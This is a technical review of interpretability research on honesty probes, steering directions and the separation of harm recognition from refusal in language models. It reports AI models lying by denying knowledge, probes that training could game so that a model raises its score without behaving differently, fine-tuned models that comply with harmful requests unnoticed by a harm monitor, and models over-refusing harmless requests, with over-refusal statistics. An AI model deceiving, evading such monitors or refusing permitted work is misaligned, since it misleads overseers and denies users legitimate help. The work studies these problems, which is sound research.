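A classifier can score well on the full dataset without detecting dishonesty. For Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while most honest replies claim to know the answer. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, with no use of activations. Some random directions do as well. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of them, and the middle 95 percent of AUROCs extended up to 0.926. An instruction-pair probe's AUROC of 0.936 is therefore much less impressive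 than it would be against a chance level of about 0.5. At a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers, this probe flagged none of the lies, even though it generally scored them higher than honest answers to the same kind of question.

The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." This left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Random directions still reached 0.733, probably because the lies and honest denials answer different questions. Three directions built from a model playing deceptive and honest characters scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the best random ones. One of these, built from characters who deny what they know, had flagged 88 percent of the lies in the full dataset but also 95 percent of the honest denials, so it was detecting denials.

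The instruction-pair probe scored 0.779 on the identical replies, somewhat better than random directions. A "knowledge direction" scored 0.793, too close to 0.779 to count as a real difference. The researchers built it from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They inserted the same denials after each question and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. The knowledge direction also beat random directions on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test had only 34 lies.

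The knowledge direction measures whether a model knows an answer, so it indicates lying only when the model denies knowing it. It would be a strange training target, since a model could improve its score by no longer representing what it knows. The test is also incomplete, because the questions still differ when the reply is held fixed, and a direction that detects their topics could separate the groups.

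### Training data that separate honesty from its companions

Von Klinski and colleagues tested probes in settings where a feature that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead. They gave the model a quiz that awarded points for wrong answers, to make false answers likelier than true ones. In another test, the model played a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 and may or may not say so. The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B.

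| Test | Instruction pairs | Role-play | DolusChat | New training mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false answers under different prompts | 0.862 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.980 |
| Both under the same persona prompt | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.976 |
| False answer is likelier | 0.399 | 0.720 | 0.639 | 1.000 |
| Character believes the false answer | 0.747 | 0.640 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| False answer obeys the format | 0.170 | 0.393 | 0.032 | 1.000 |

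The first two columns are Goldowsky-Dill's probes. DolusChat, a dataset from Cundy and Gleave, pairs honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, so a probe can't infer the label from the prompt. A probe trained on DolusChat did well on the shared persona prompt but had the worst score in the table when the false answer followed the format. It was trained on 129,776 responses, so the low score was not due to a small dataset.

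When a question in the new mixture demands a wrong answer, the model assigns more than 99 percent of the probability to that answer. These examples therefore separate truth from both likelihood and obedience.

The same approach would work for the other correlates of honesty. Each needs both honest and deceptive examples. If all the added recitals were honest, for instance, a probe could learn to treat acting as a sign of honesty.

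| Companion | Honest example | Deceptive example |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I do not know the answer" from a model that doesn't know | The same sentence from a model that knows |
| Deceptive subject matter | An actor recites a student's false excuse | A student character uses the excuse to fool a teacher |
| Sincere tone | A brash, unhedged true answer | A careful, apologetic false answer |
| Obedience | A true answer that breaks an instruction | A false answer that follows it |

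Tone is the least tested of these. Kumar's experiments come closest to testing it, but he applied each style to both honest and deceptive answers. A harder test would use lies that sound more sincere than the honest answers.

Developers would have to construct most of these examples deliberately. If lying and following a dishonest instruction agree in 95 percent of cases, developers would need about 500 examples to find 25 where the two differ, and at 99 percent they would need 2,500. A balanced design with four companions, each present or absent, has 16 combinations. With 25 lies and 25 honest answers for each combination, it would need 800 examples, and each further companion would double the total.

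The labels would be harder to get than the text. A false answer in a sincere tone is a lie only if the model represents it as false, so someone has to check the model's belief separately, as the MASK benchmark does. For recitals and role-play, someone also has to decide whether the listener is being misled.

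## Whether the direction that best detects truth is the one the model uses

In the steering experiments on truth, steering along the mean difference often changed a model's answers more than steering along the direction of an equally accurate probe. There are statistical reasons why the best direction for detection can differ from the best direction for control, and several recent experiments have measured how far apart the two are.

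### Detectors and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, with classifiers trained on brain recordings to tell, for example, whether someone is imagining moving the left hand or the right. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that a classifier's large weights can mislead about where in the brain the relevant activity occurs. An accurate classifier is enough for a brain-computer interface, but a surgeon who used its weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

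They distinguish the weights that best extract a signal from the pattern the signal leaves across the measurements. Suppose two classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the measurements vary together within a class. The best linear detector is then

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference. The pattern is Δμ itself.

Their example has two measurements, x₁ and x₂. One class has its mean at (1.5, 0) and the other at (−1.5, 0), so Δμ = (3, 0) and x₂ is useless on its own. Within each class, x₁ has variance 1.02, x₂ has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The determinant of Σ is 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² = 0.063, which gives

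Σ⁻¹Δμ = (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) / 0.063 = (7.1, 14.3)

This vector points along (1, 2), so the best detector gives x₂, which is useless on its own, twice the weight of x₁. For reasons unrelated to the class, x₂ tends to be low when x₁ is high, so adding 2x₂ cancels much of the noise in x₁. The variance within a class falls from 1.02 for x₁ alone to 1.02 − 1.20 + 0.60 = 0.42 for x₁ + 2x₂, while the gap between the class means stays at 3. The AUROC rises from 0.982 to 0.999.

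Suppose a developer wants to raise the score x₁ + 2x₂ by 3, the full gap between the classes. The shortest push that does this adds (0.6, 1.2). It runs along the detector, as does the push from training through a linear probe. A push along the pattern raises the score by the same amount by adding (3, 0). The push along the detector moves x₁ only a fifth as far, and it shifts x₂ by about three standard deviations, to values that almost never occur in either class.

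Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with the activation. If they respond only to x₁, the push along the detector has a fifth of the effect of the other push. But the later layers, like the detector, may need to cancel the noise. If they compute x₁ + 2x₂, the two pushes have the same effect, even though the one along the detector is less than half as long. So the formula shows that the directions can differ, but it doesn't show which one a model responds to.

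Haufe and colleagues also show how to recover the pattern from a fitted detector, by multiplying its weights by the covariance of all the data, both classes together. With equally common classes, x₁ has an overall variance of 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, and the calculation is

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

This points along Δμ again. A developer who already has a linear probe can convert it this way and try steering along both directions.

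### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested which direction language models respond to, using a family of directions that runs from the detector to the mean difference:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much of the correction for scatter within the classes remains. Nearly all of it remains when λ is near 0, and the direction approaches the mean difference as λ becomes very large. The unit for λ is τ, the average variance within a class. In the two-dimensional example, τ is 0.585. Setting λ to τ changes the detector from (1, 2) to (1, 0.41), and setting it to 10τ gives (1, 0.05).

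The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer just under halfway through each model. The truthfulness directions came from true and false answers in TruthfulQA, and the sentiment directions from 2,000 Yelp reviews. The measure of steering toward truth was how much steering along a direction widened the gap between the log-probability of the true answer and that of the most probable false one. For sentiment, the experiments added "Overall, the experience was" to a review and compared the model's odds of continuing with positive and negative words.

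To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker also applied each push to 200 neutral sentences and chose strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on those sentences by the same small amount.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse detector, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ shifted the answers 21 percent as much as the mean difference did in Llama, 25 percent in Qwen and 64 percent in Gemma.

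A simple formula accounts for much of this. If a model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, then

relative effect = relative strength of the push × cosine of the angle to Δμ

Near the detector end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as those along the mean difference. For truthfulness in Qwen at λ = τ, the formula predicted a relative effect of 0.33, and the measured value was 0.25. Across the whole family, the predicted and measured curves correlated at 0.91 or higher for every model and concept. In terms of the two-dimensional example, these models behaved more as if their later layers responded to x₁ than to x₁ + 2x₂. The formula fit Gemma less well. Gemma's measured effect for truthfulness was 0.64, almost twice the predicted 0.33, so the part of the push at right angles to the mean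 difference probably mattered there.

For sentiment, the best probe had 0.99 to 1.11 times the steering effect of the mean difference. On these results, the gap between detection and control depends on the concept. But the sentiment probe was trained on the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase about the experience. The truthfulness prompts also differed, since only the steering version began with an instruction. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ relative to the mean difference.

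| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the results for sentiment and truthfulness look much alike in Llama and Qwen, so most of the apparent difference between the concepts may have come from the prompts. The directions in the matched sentiment test were also estimated from much shorter texts, which might account for some of the change. In Gemma, removing the instruction raised the truthfulness ratio above 1, mainly because the effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The effect of the direction at τ fell less, from about 0.36 to 0.25.

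The size of the gap is therefore unstable, and a developer can't assume that the 21 percent found for Llama will hold for another prompt. The ordering is much more stable, since the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the ones that detected best in all six matched comparisons. These experiments measured the margin between a true and a false answer, and steering can widen that margin without changing which answer the model gives.

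The probe direction did better for a third concept, whether the model can answer a question at all, than it had for truthfulness. Sadeghi and Becker used trivia questions and counted how often steering made a model say it didn't know instead of giving a wrong answer it was unsure of. Steering along the mean difference raised this rate by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, while steering along the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. The texts and the measure of success both differ from those in the truthfulness experiment, so the comparison between concepts is loose. Still, the probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma.

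They also transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, a transferred probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred mean difference kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 pairs. The comparison favors probes somewhat, because AUROCs near 1 leave little room for differences, and imperfect maps may account for some of the lost steering. But a developer who finds that a probe still detects a concept after transfer has little assurance that the matching steering direction will work in the new model.

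### Weight on directions the model ignores

Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from class averages and covariances, whereas most researchers fit probes by regression. For examples labeled 0 or 1, ridge regression produces the same family of directions, with the ridge penalty in place of λ, because the covariance between the activations and the label is proportional to Δμ. The results of Emneby and colleagues therefore show a similar effect for a numerical target, birth year. An unpenalized probe barely changed Llama-2-7B's answers, while a ridge probe chosen by intervention came close to the direction from Distributed Alignment Search.

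Their other experiment shows the cause more clearly. It uses a four-layer transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor has to track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities is called a belief state, though it has nothing to do with believing or lying about a claim. The setup is useful because researchers can calculate the right belief state for any sequence and the right output for any belief state.

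Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so their data had no sampling noise. They pushed the activations toward chosen belief states and compared the model's output with the correct output. For the alignment search, they computed the prediction error from a linear readout fitted to the directions the search found.

| Method | Error in predicting the belief state | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction |
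|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 |
| Ridge probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
| Distributed Alignment Search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

The ridge probe's predictions had about 42 times the error of the least-squares probe's, but its interventions had about 110 times less.

Least squares divides covariance by variance, so it can give a very large weight to a direction with very little variance. Here, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. At that variance, a covariance of 10⁻¹² is enough for a weight of a million. A change of only a millionth in the activation along such a direction raises the score by 1, but is far too small to affect the output. If a model could make that change during training, it could raise its score without behaving any differently.

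In the birth-year experiment, much of the covariance was probably due to chance. Of the 4,096 uncorrelated directions in Llama's activations, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. The small transformer's data were complete, so noise can't explain its result and more data wouldn't have fixed the probe. Emneby and colleagues take no position on where the covariance came from in that case.

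Directions that have no effect individually might still have one in combination. A Distributed Alignment Search on Llama tested this using only the 100 directions to which the least-squares probe gave the most weight, and found nothing that moved the predicted decade. But these directions held only about 35 percent of the probe's squared weight, so the search didn't cover most of it.

High variance along a direction is also not enough to make it good for steering. The best ridge direction for birth years had a variance of 3.8 and gave little weight to a direction with a variance of 25,570. As the ridge penalty grows, the probe turns toward the direction of greatest covariance with the target, and on Llama too large a penalty made the interventions worse again.

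Neither experiment involved honesty or truth. The mathematics covers regression on numerical targets, but most honesty probes use logistic regression, which may behave differently. Emneby and colleagues show why an unpenalized probe is likely to put weight on directions the model ignores, but they don't prove that a penalized probe will find the directions the model uses.

### A truth probe taken apart

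Tiwari and colleagues studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B in a setting closer to lying, where the model was instructed to deceive. They ranked the 16,384 features of their sparse autoencoder in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is the feature's direction. The second used the gradient of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", which measures how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the answer.

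The two rankings had little in common. They shared 2 of their top 16 features, 12 of their top 100, and 22 of their top 200. Still, 22 is more than the two or three features that two random lists of 200 would share.

Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for probe-only features. The probe's direction as a whole still affects behavior, since 18.1 percent of answers flipped when Tiwari and colleagues removed all of it. Removing just 16 shared features flipped 12.1 percent, two-thirds as many, while removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe flipped 6.8 percent.

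Alignment is a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. The amount a feature adds to the probe's score is

contribution = activation of the feature × w·d

A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and a typical activation of 0.1 contributes 0.05 to the score, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and an activation of 10 contributes 1. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the score flipped 17.6 percent of answers. Only 3 of those features were among the 16 best aligned. Researchers can therefore use probe weights, combined with activation sizes, to help find features that drive behavior.

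The gradient ranking was also unreliable. Removing its top 16 features flipped only 5.4 percent of answers, because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and removing a feature is a large one. The 12 percent overlap is therefore between two imperfect lists. It shows that probe weights alone don't identify the features that matter, but not that only 12 percent of the probe's signal affects the model.

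The flips also made the model less accurate. On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so many more answers could flip to "False". The flip rate was still higher for "True" answers, at 12 percent, than for "False" answers, at 4 percent. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent, which implies that about 74 of the 90 flips turned a right answer into a wrong one.

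Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them biases the model toward "False" regardless of the facts. These features drive the answer, but removing them doesn't make the model more truthful. The researchers didn't test whether strengthening the features would restore correct answers or just make the model answer "True" more often.

### Equal accuracy, different directions

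Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic regression probes to the same activations with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed between 98 and 100 percent, but the most penalized probe and the unpenalized one shared only about 4 of their 30 most heavily weighted features. Accuracy alone would have given a developer no reason to choose one over the other.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, report a probe direction whose removal had no useful effect. They asked Minerva-7B, an Italian-English model, questions that assume a falsehood, such as how many people live in London, the capital of France. They collected 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood even though its late layers ranked the right name among the ten most likely words. Removing the direction for the false name from those layers led the model to answer 11 of the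 25 correctly, according to human annotators. Removing the direction of a truth probe corrected none of the replies and changed only 3.

This comparison is biased against the probe. The probe was 77 percent accurate at layer 10, but the researchers removed its direction from layers 19 to 29, where probe accuracy was about 61 percent. They had also trained it to distinguish prompts with a false premise from prompts with a true one. If the model used that signal to notice false premises, removing it should make corrections rarer, so finding no corrections is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. A better test would be to strengthen the direction, or to remove it when the model does correct the falsehood. The other intervention could succeed more easily, because removing the direction for a name makes it harder for the model to say that name.

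Steering with the mean difference sometimes fails too. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports steering with seven kinds of direction, including a probe's weights, the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, and three trained adapters. In small evaluations, all of them changed the output, but not in the intended way. A likely reason is that a model may represent that it is about to fail without having the right answer anywhere in its activations, in which case steering along a single direction could not supply it.

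Probe directions are often partly causal, but they are rarely the best way to change behavior, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show how much its direction influences behavior. In Sadeghi and Becker's original experiment, the best truthfulness probes for Llama and Gemma had almost the same AUROC (0.960 and 0.968), but at λ = τ the probe direction had 21 percent of the effect of the mean difference in Llama and 64 percent in Gemma.

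## Harm recognition, refusal and cautious wording

A chat model that turns down a request for a forged medical certificate does at least three things. It recognizes that the request is harmful, decides to refuse, and writes an apologetic reply. A "harmlessness" probe might detect any of these. They usually occur together, but a model can also recognize harm and help anyway, refuse a request it represents as harmless, or apologize at length and then comply.

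### The two missing kinds of example

Researchers usually fit a harmfulness or refusal direction to harmful requests and everyday ones. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses 450 plainly harmful requests from AdvBench and 450 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Chat models refuse nearly all the AdvBench prompts and answer nearly all the Alpaca ones, so the data fill only two cells of this table.

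| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Filled: plain requests for help with a crime | Usually empty: harmful requests that the model goes along with |
| Harmless request | Usually empty: innocent requests that sound alarming | Filled: everyday questions and tasks |

In the two filled cells, "harmful" and "refused" are the same label, as truth and the prescribed answer were in Jayabahu's ally trials. A probe fitted on those cells therefore can't separate the model's judgment of harm from its decision to refuse.

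Harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it answers are harder to collect, because they differ from model to model. To find the first kind, researchers often run a model on XSTest, a set of innocent prompts containing words like "kill", and keep the ones it refuses. Llama 3 8B, for example, wouldn't explain how to "strangle options", which is a trading strategy, or how to sever one's employment with a company. Sorry-Bench is one source of the second kind. It covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.

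Harmful and harmless requests also tend to differ in vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested harmfulness probes on XSTest's harmless prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process, and the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of them as harmful. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), the words that scored highest on the probes included "say" and "top".

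The wording of a refusal is a further confounder for any probe that reads the model's reply. In older models, the wording hardly varied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 refusals without explanation from GPT-4o, and 72 percent were identical. Newer models refuse in more varied language and give reasons, which should make it easier to separate the decision to refuse from its wording. Refusal wording can also appear without a refusal. In one example from *SafeDepth* (2026), researchers took part of a model's internal state from its run on a harmful request and copied it into its run on a harmless one about software vulnerabilities. The model opened with something like a refusal, then discussed how developers can repair the vulnerabilities.

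### A direction that drives refusal

The best-known causal result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful prompts and on 128 harmless ones, at many layers and token positions. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that changed refusal most effectively on separate prompts while changing little else. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing most harmful ones.

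By the standards of the third view, this is strong evidence about refusal, since one direction per model passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. It doesn't establish how the models recognize harm, because the prompts came from the two filled cells, the researchers selected the direction for its effect on refusal, and they didn't measure whether the model judged a request to be harmful. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Steering may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have forced a refusal for which the model then produced a justification.

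The measurements also mixed the decision to refuse with the wording of the reply. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A second classifier judged whether the content was safe, so it could catch replies that apologized but still gave harmful help. It can't detect when a helpful answer to a harmless request is miscounted as a refusal, because an answer about yoga, for example, is safe whether or not the model apologizes first.

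### Reading the request and reading the decision

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful and harmless requests, both refused and accepted, in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that a chat template adds to signal the model's turn. The model has processed the full request at both points, but it refuses much less reliably without the closing markers. In Llama 3, leaving them out lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96 to 59 percent. This suggests that part of the decision forms only at the end of the prompt.

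At each token, they averaged the activations for the two usual kinds of example and scored the unusual ones with

s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for answered harmless requests)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the activations at a token track harm, s should be positive for harmful requests that the model answered and negative for harmless ones that it refused. If they track refusal, the signs should be the other way round. On average, the last token of the instruction showed the pattern for harm in all three models. The last token of the prompt showed the pattern for refusal, though in Llama 2 only in later layers.

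The averages hide a lot of variation. Zhao and colleagues also used the reading at the instruction's last token to classify individual requests from the two unusual cells, with these results in percent:

| Model | Refused harmless requests classed as harmless | Answered harmful requests classed as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

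When models refused harmless requests, they had usually registered that the requests were harmless, so the error seems to lie mostly in the decision to refuse. The results are more mixed for harmful requests that models answered. Qwen2 seemed to register almost half of these as harmless, so it may not have recognized the harm at all. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a developer would have to repair the link from recognition to refusal if the model judged the request correctly, but provide better safety data if it didn't, and that refusal rates can't distinguish the two cases.

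Probing at the instruction's last token introduces a confounder, because the probe may partly detect how a request ends. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the identity of that token explained the readings along a harm direction in 71 of 75 runs. Zhao and colleagues also drew their harmful requests from different datasets, because they needed Sorry-Bench to find enough that the models would answer.

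### The inverted reply

Zhao and colleagues built two steering directions from differences in mean activations, a harm direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3, adding the harm direction at its best layer raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 94 percent, and adding the refusal direction raised it to 100 percent. The harm direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models.

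A model could refuse either because its judgment of the request has changed or because it has been forced to refuse, so they designed a task in which the two causes lead to different replies. After each request, they added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that came to see a harmless request as harmful should therefore switch from "No" to "Certainly", a word that normally begins a helpful answer. The table gives the typical outcomes.

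| Steering | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| None | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Toward harm | Switches to "Certainly" | |
| Away from harm | | Switches to "No" |
| Toward refusal | Mostly stays at "No" | |
| Away from refusal | Tends toward "Certainly" | Mostly stays at "Certainly" |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgment, while the refusal direction produces refusals without necessarily changing it. The evidence for the harm direction is good, because steering along it made the models say a word that refusal steering would suppress. The evidence for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the right answer for a harmless request and a typical refusal. If steering along that direction made the model say "No" regardless of its judgment, the answer would hide any change in that judgment.

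Steering away from refusal tended to make the model call harmless requests harmful. This is hard to explain if the refusal direction represents harm, but easy to explain if it mainly controls the choice between yes and no. Replies without yes-or-no associations, such as "A" and "B", would make a cleaner test. The researchers added the harm direction only before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect otherwise.

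There may not be a single harm direction either. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, while the matching refusal direction averaged 0.89. Steering Qwen2 away from harm with this category's own direction made it call all of the category's requests harmless. Steering with the direction for political campaigning made it call 32 percent of them harmless, and steering with the average direction over all categories, 52 percent. A probe for harm in general could therefore miss some kinds of harm.

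### Newer models

Later work has mostly supported the separation between harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) found that the harm and refusal directions diverge at certain layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and reported the same structure across five model families. In *SafeDepth*, 62 of 200 harmful prompts got a harmful answer even though the internal reading was on the dangerous side.

The causal evidence is less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the inverted-reply test on two newer models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies from Qwen2.5 14B and, in a first run, 23 percent of replies from Llama 3.1 8B. A second run on Llama added a random direction of the same size as a control. In that run, steering along the harm direction flipped no replies and pushed them toward "safe".

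Reblitz-Richardson also tested what refusal depends on. He used interchange interventions, swapping activations between matched requests only along directions for moral content. On OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, swapping along 16 directions reproduced 66 percent of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgment but only 24 percent of its effect on refusal. A single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 79 percent of the effect on judgment and 85 percent of the effect on refusal.

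These results suggest that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow signal for harm, while in Llama it depends on much of what drives moral judgment. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's accuracy on moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent and hardly affected OLMo's. However, the OLMo result is based on 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. Developers can't assume that training on refusal will or won't affect a model's moral judgment.

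### Several directions for refusal

Arditi and colleagues found one direction per model that drives refusal, which doesn't mean there is only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others by gradient descent. Their loss favored directions that increase refusal when added, reduce it when removed, and otherwise leave the model's answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found whole cones of such directions, of the form

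r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are unit vectors at right angles to one another. Every model they tested had cones with up to five dimensions, although the directions became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew.

Perpendicular directions might seem to be independent mechanisms, because removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged. If r·v = 0, then

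r·(h − (v·h)v) = r·h

But this holds only at the point of removal. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along v and 0 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. That layer normally raises the r component to 1, but removing v beforehand keeps it at 0. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

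They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several refusal directions that approximately met this criterion, and removing more of them together affected refusal more. But they optimized all the directions toward the same example replies, so the directions may be less distinct than they appear.

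Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in Llama 2, but this doesn't make them independent. Steering along the harm direction causes refusals, so the model's representation of harm presumably affects refusal through later layers. And if a model has several ways to refuse, a probe for one of them can miss refusals produced by another.

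### Over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a request that sounds harmful but is benign. Text models now do this less often on the standard tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the classic benchmarks as close to saturated on six current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably means they answer nearly all the harmless prompts. Models that take spoken requests do worse. On *AOR-Bench* (2026), the average over-refusal rate was 66.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8 percent for Qwen3-Omni.

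Steering along a refusal direction makes over-refusal worse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose prompts so that each model, before steering, refused 50 of 100 harmful prompts and 50 of 100 harmless ones. They built 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, such as refusing to help with a crime, declining a task the model can't do, and asking for missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another.

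Steering along any of the 11 directions raised the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts together. Under strong steering along the main safety direction, Gemma 2 9B refused all of the harmful and harmless prompts, Llama 3 8B refused 99 percent of the harmful ones and 100 percent of the harmless ones, and Qwen 7B refused 94 and 97 percent. The share of correct responses stayed at about half in every case. Joad and colleagues report that the two refusal rates also rose in parallel at lower steering strengths.

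The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. Some made the model stress that it isn't human, some made it say it was confused, and others made it give moral judgments or warn about illegality. So the decision to refuse and the style of the refusal are partly separate in these models, even though steering along a direction changes both.

On XSTest, the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent produced more refusals of harmful requests than the mean-difference direction did at any given rate of over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction for over-refusal differs from the one for refusing harmful requests and varies across layers. A developer might therefore be able to reduce over-refusal without reducing refusals of harmful requests, but probably not with a single direction.

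### What training on each signal could produce

The table sketches how training on each signal could go wrong. The outcomes are hypothetical, and training might stop well short of them.

| What training rewards | A question about how to kill a Python process | A request for a false story about a local candidate |
|---|---|---|
| A lower harm reading | The model gives the command | The model writes the story and no longer represents it as harmful |
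| A higher refusal reading | The model says it can't help with killing | The model refuses |
| More cautious wording | The model gives the command after a warning about violence | The model writes the story after a paragraph on the dangers of misinformation |

Text-based scores can also combine how cautiously a reply is worded with what the model decides to provide. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades responses from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a reply that scolds the user or blocks even safe alternatives). Level 2 covers both hedging and leaving out key details. An answer that gives full instructions after a warning could therefore get the same grade as one that withholds the dangerous part, although only the second prevents harm.

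The harm reading has a different weakness: it describes the request, not the model's response. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm reading at the end of the instruction barely changed. A developer who monitored only this reading would have missed the change in behavior. Accurate harm recognition doesn't make a model harmless, but it is worth preserving because a model must recognize harm to avoid it selectively.

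The refusal direction is harder to dismiss, because it does cause the behavior. It could even seem to cause harmlessness, since a model that refuses everything never helps with harm. But developers want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers the rest, so a better measure is

selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

In the experiment by Joad and colleagues, Gemma's selectivity was 0 both before steering (0.5 − 0.5) and after it (1 − 1). The direction caused refusal but was only a correlate of selective refusal. The difference was not visible in the fitting data because every refusal in them was of something harmful.

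Most real requests are harmless, so training a model to refuse more can block many harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 45 of them along with 19 of the 950 harmless ones. A developer then trains it toward a higher refusal reading until it refuses all 50 harmful requests and 285 harmless ones. The average refusal reading would show a large improvement, although only 5 of the 271 additional refusals prevent harm.

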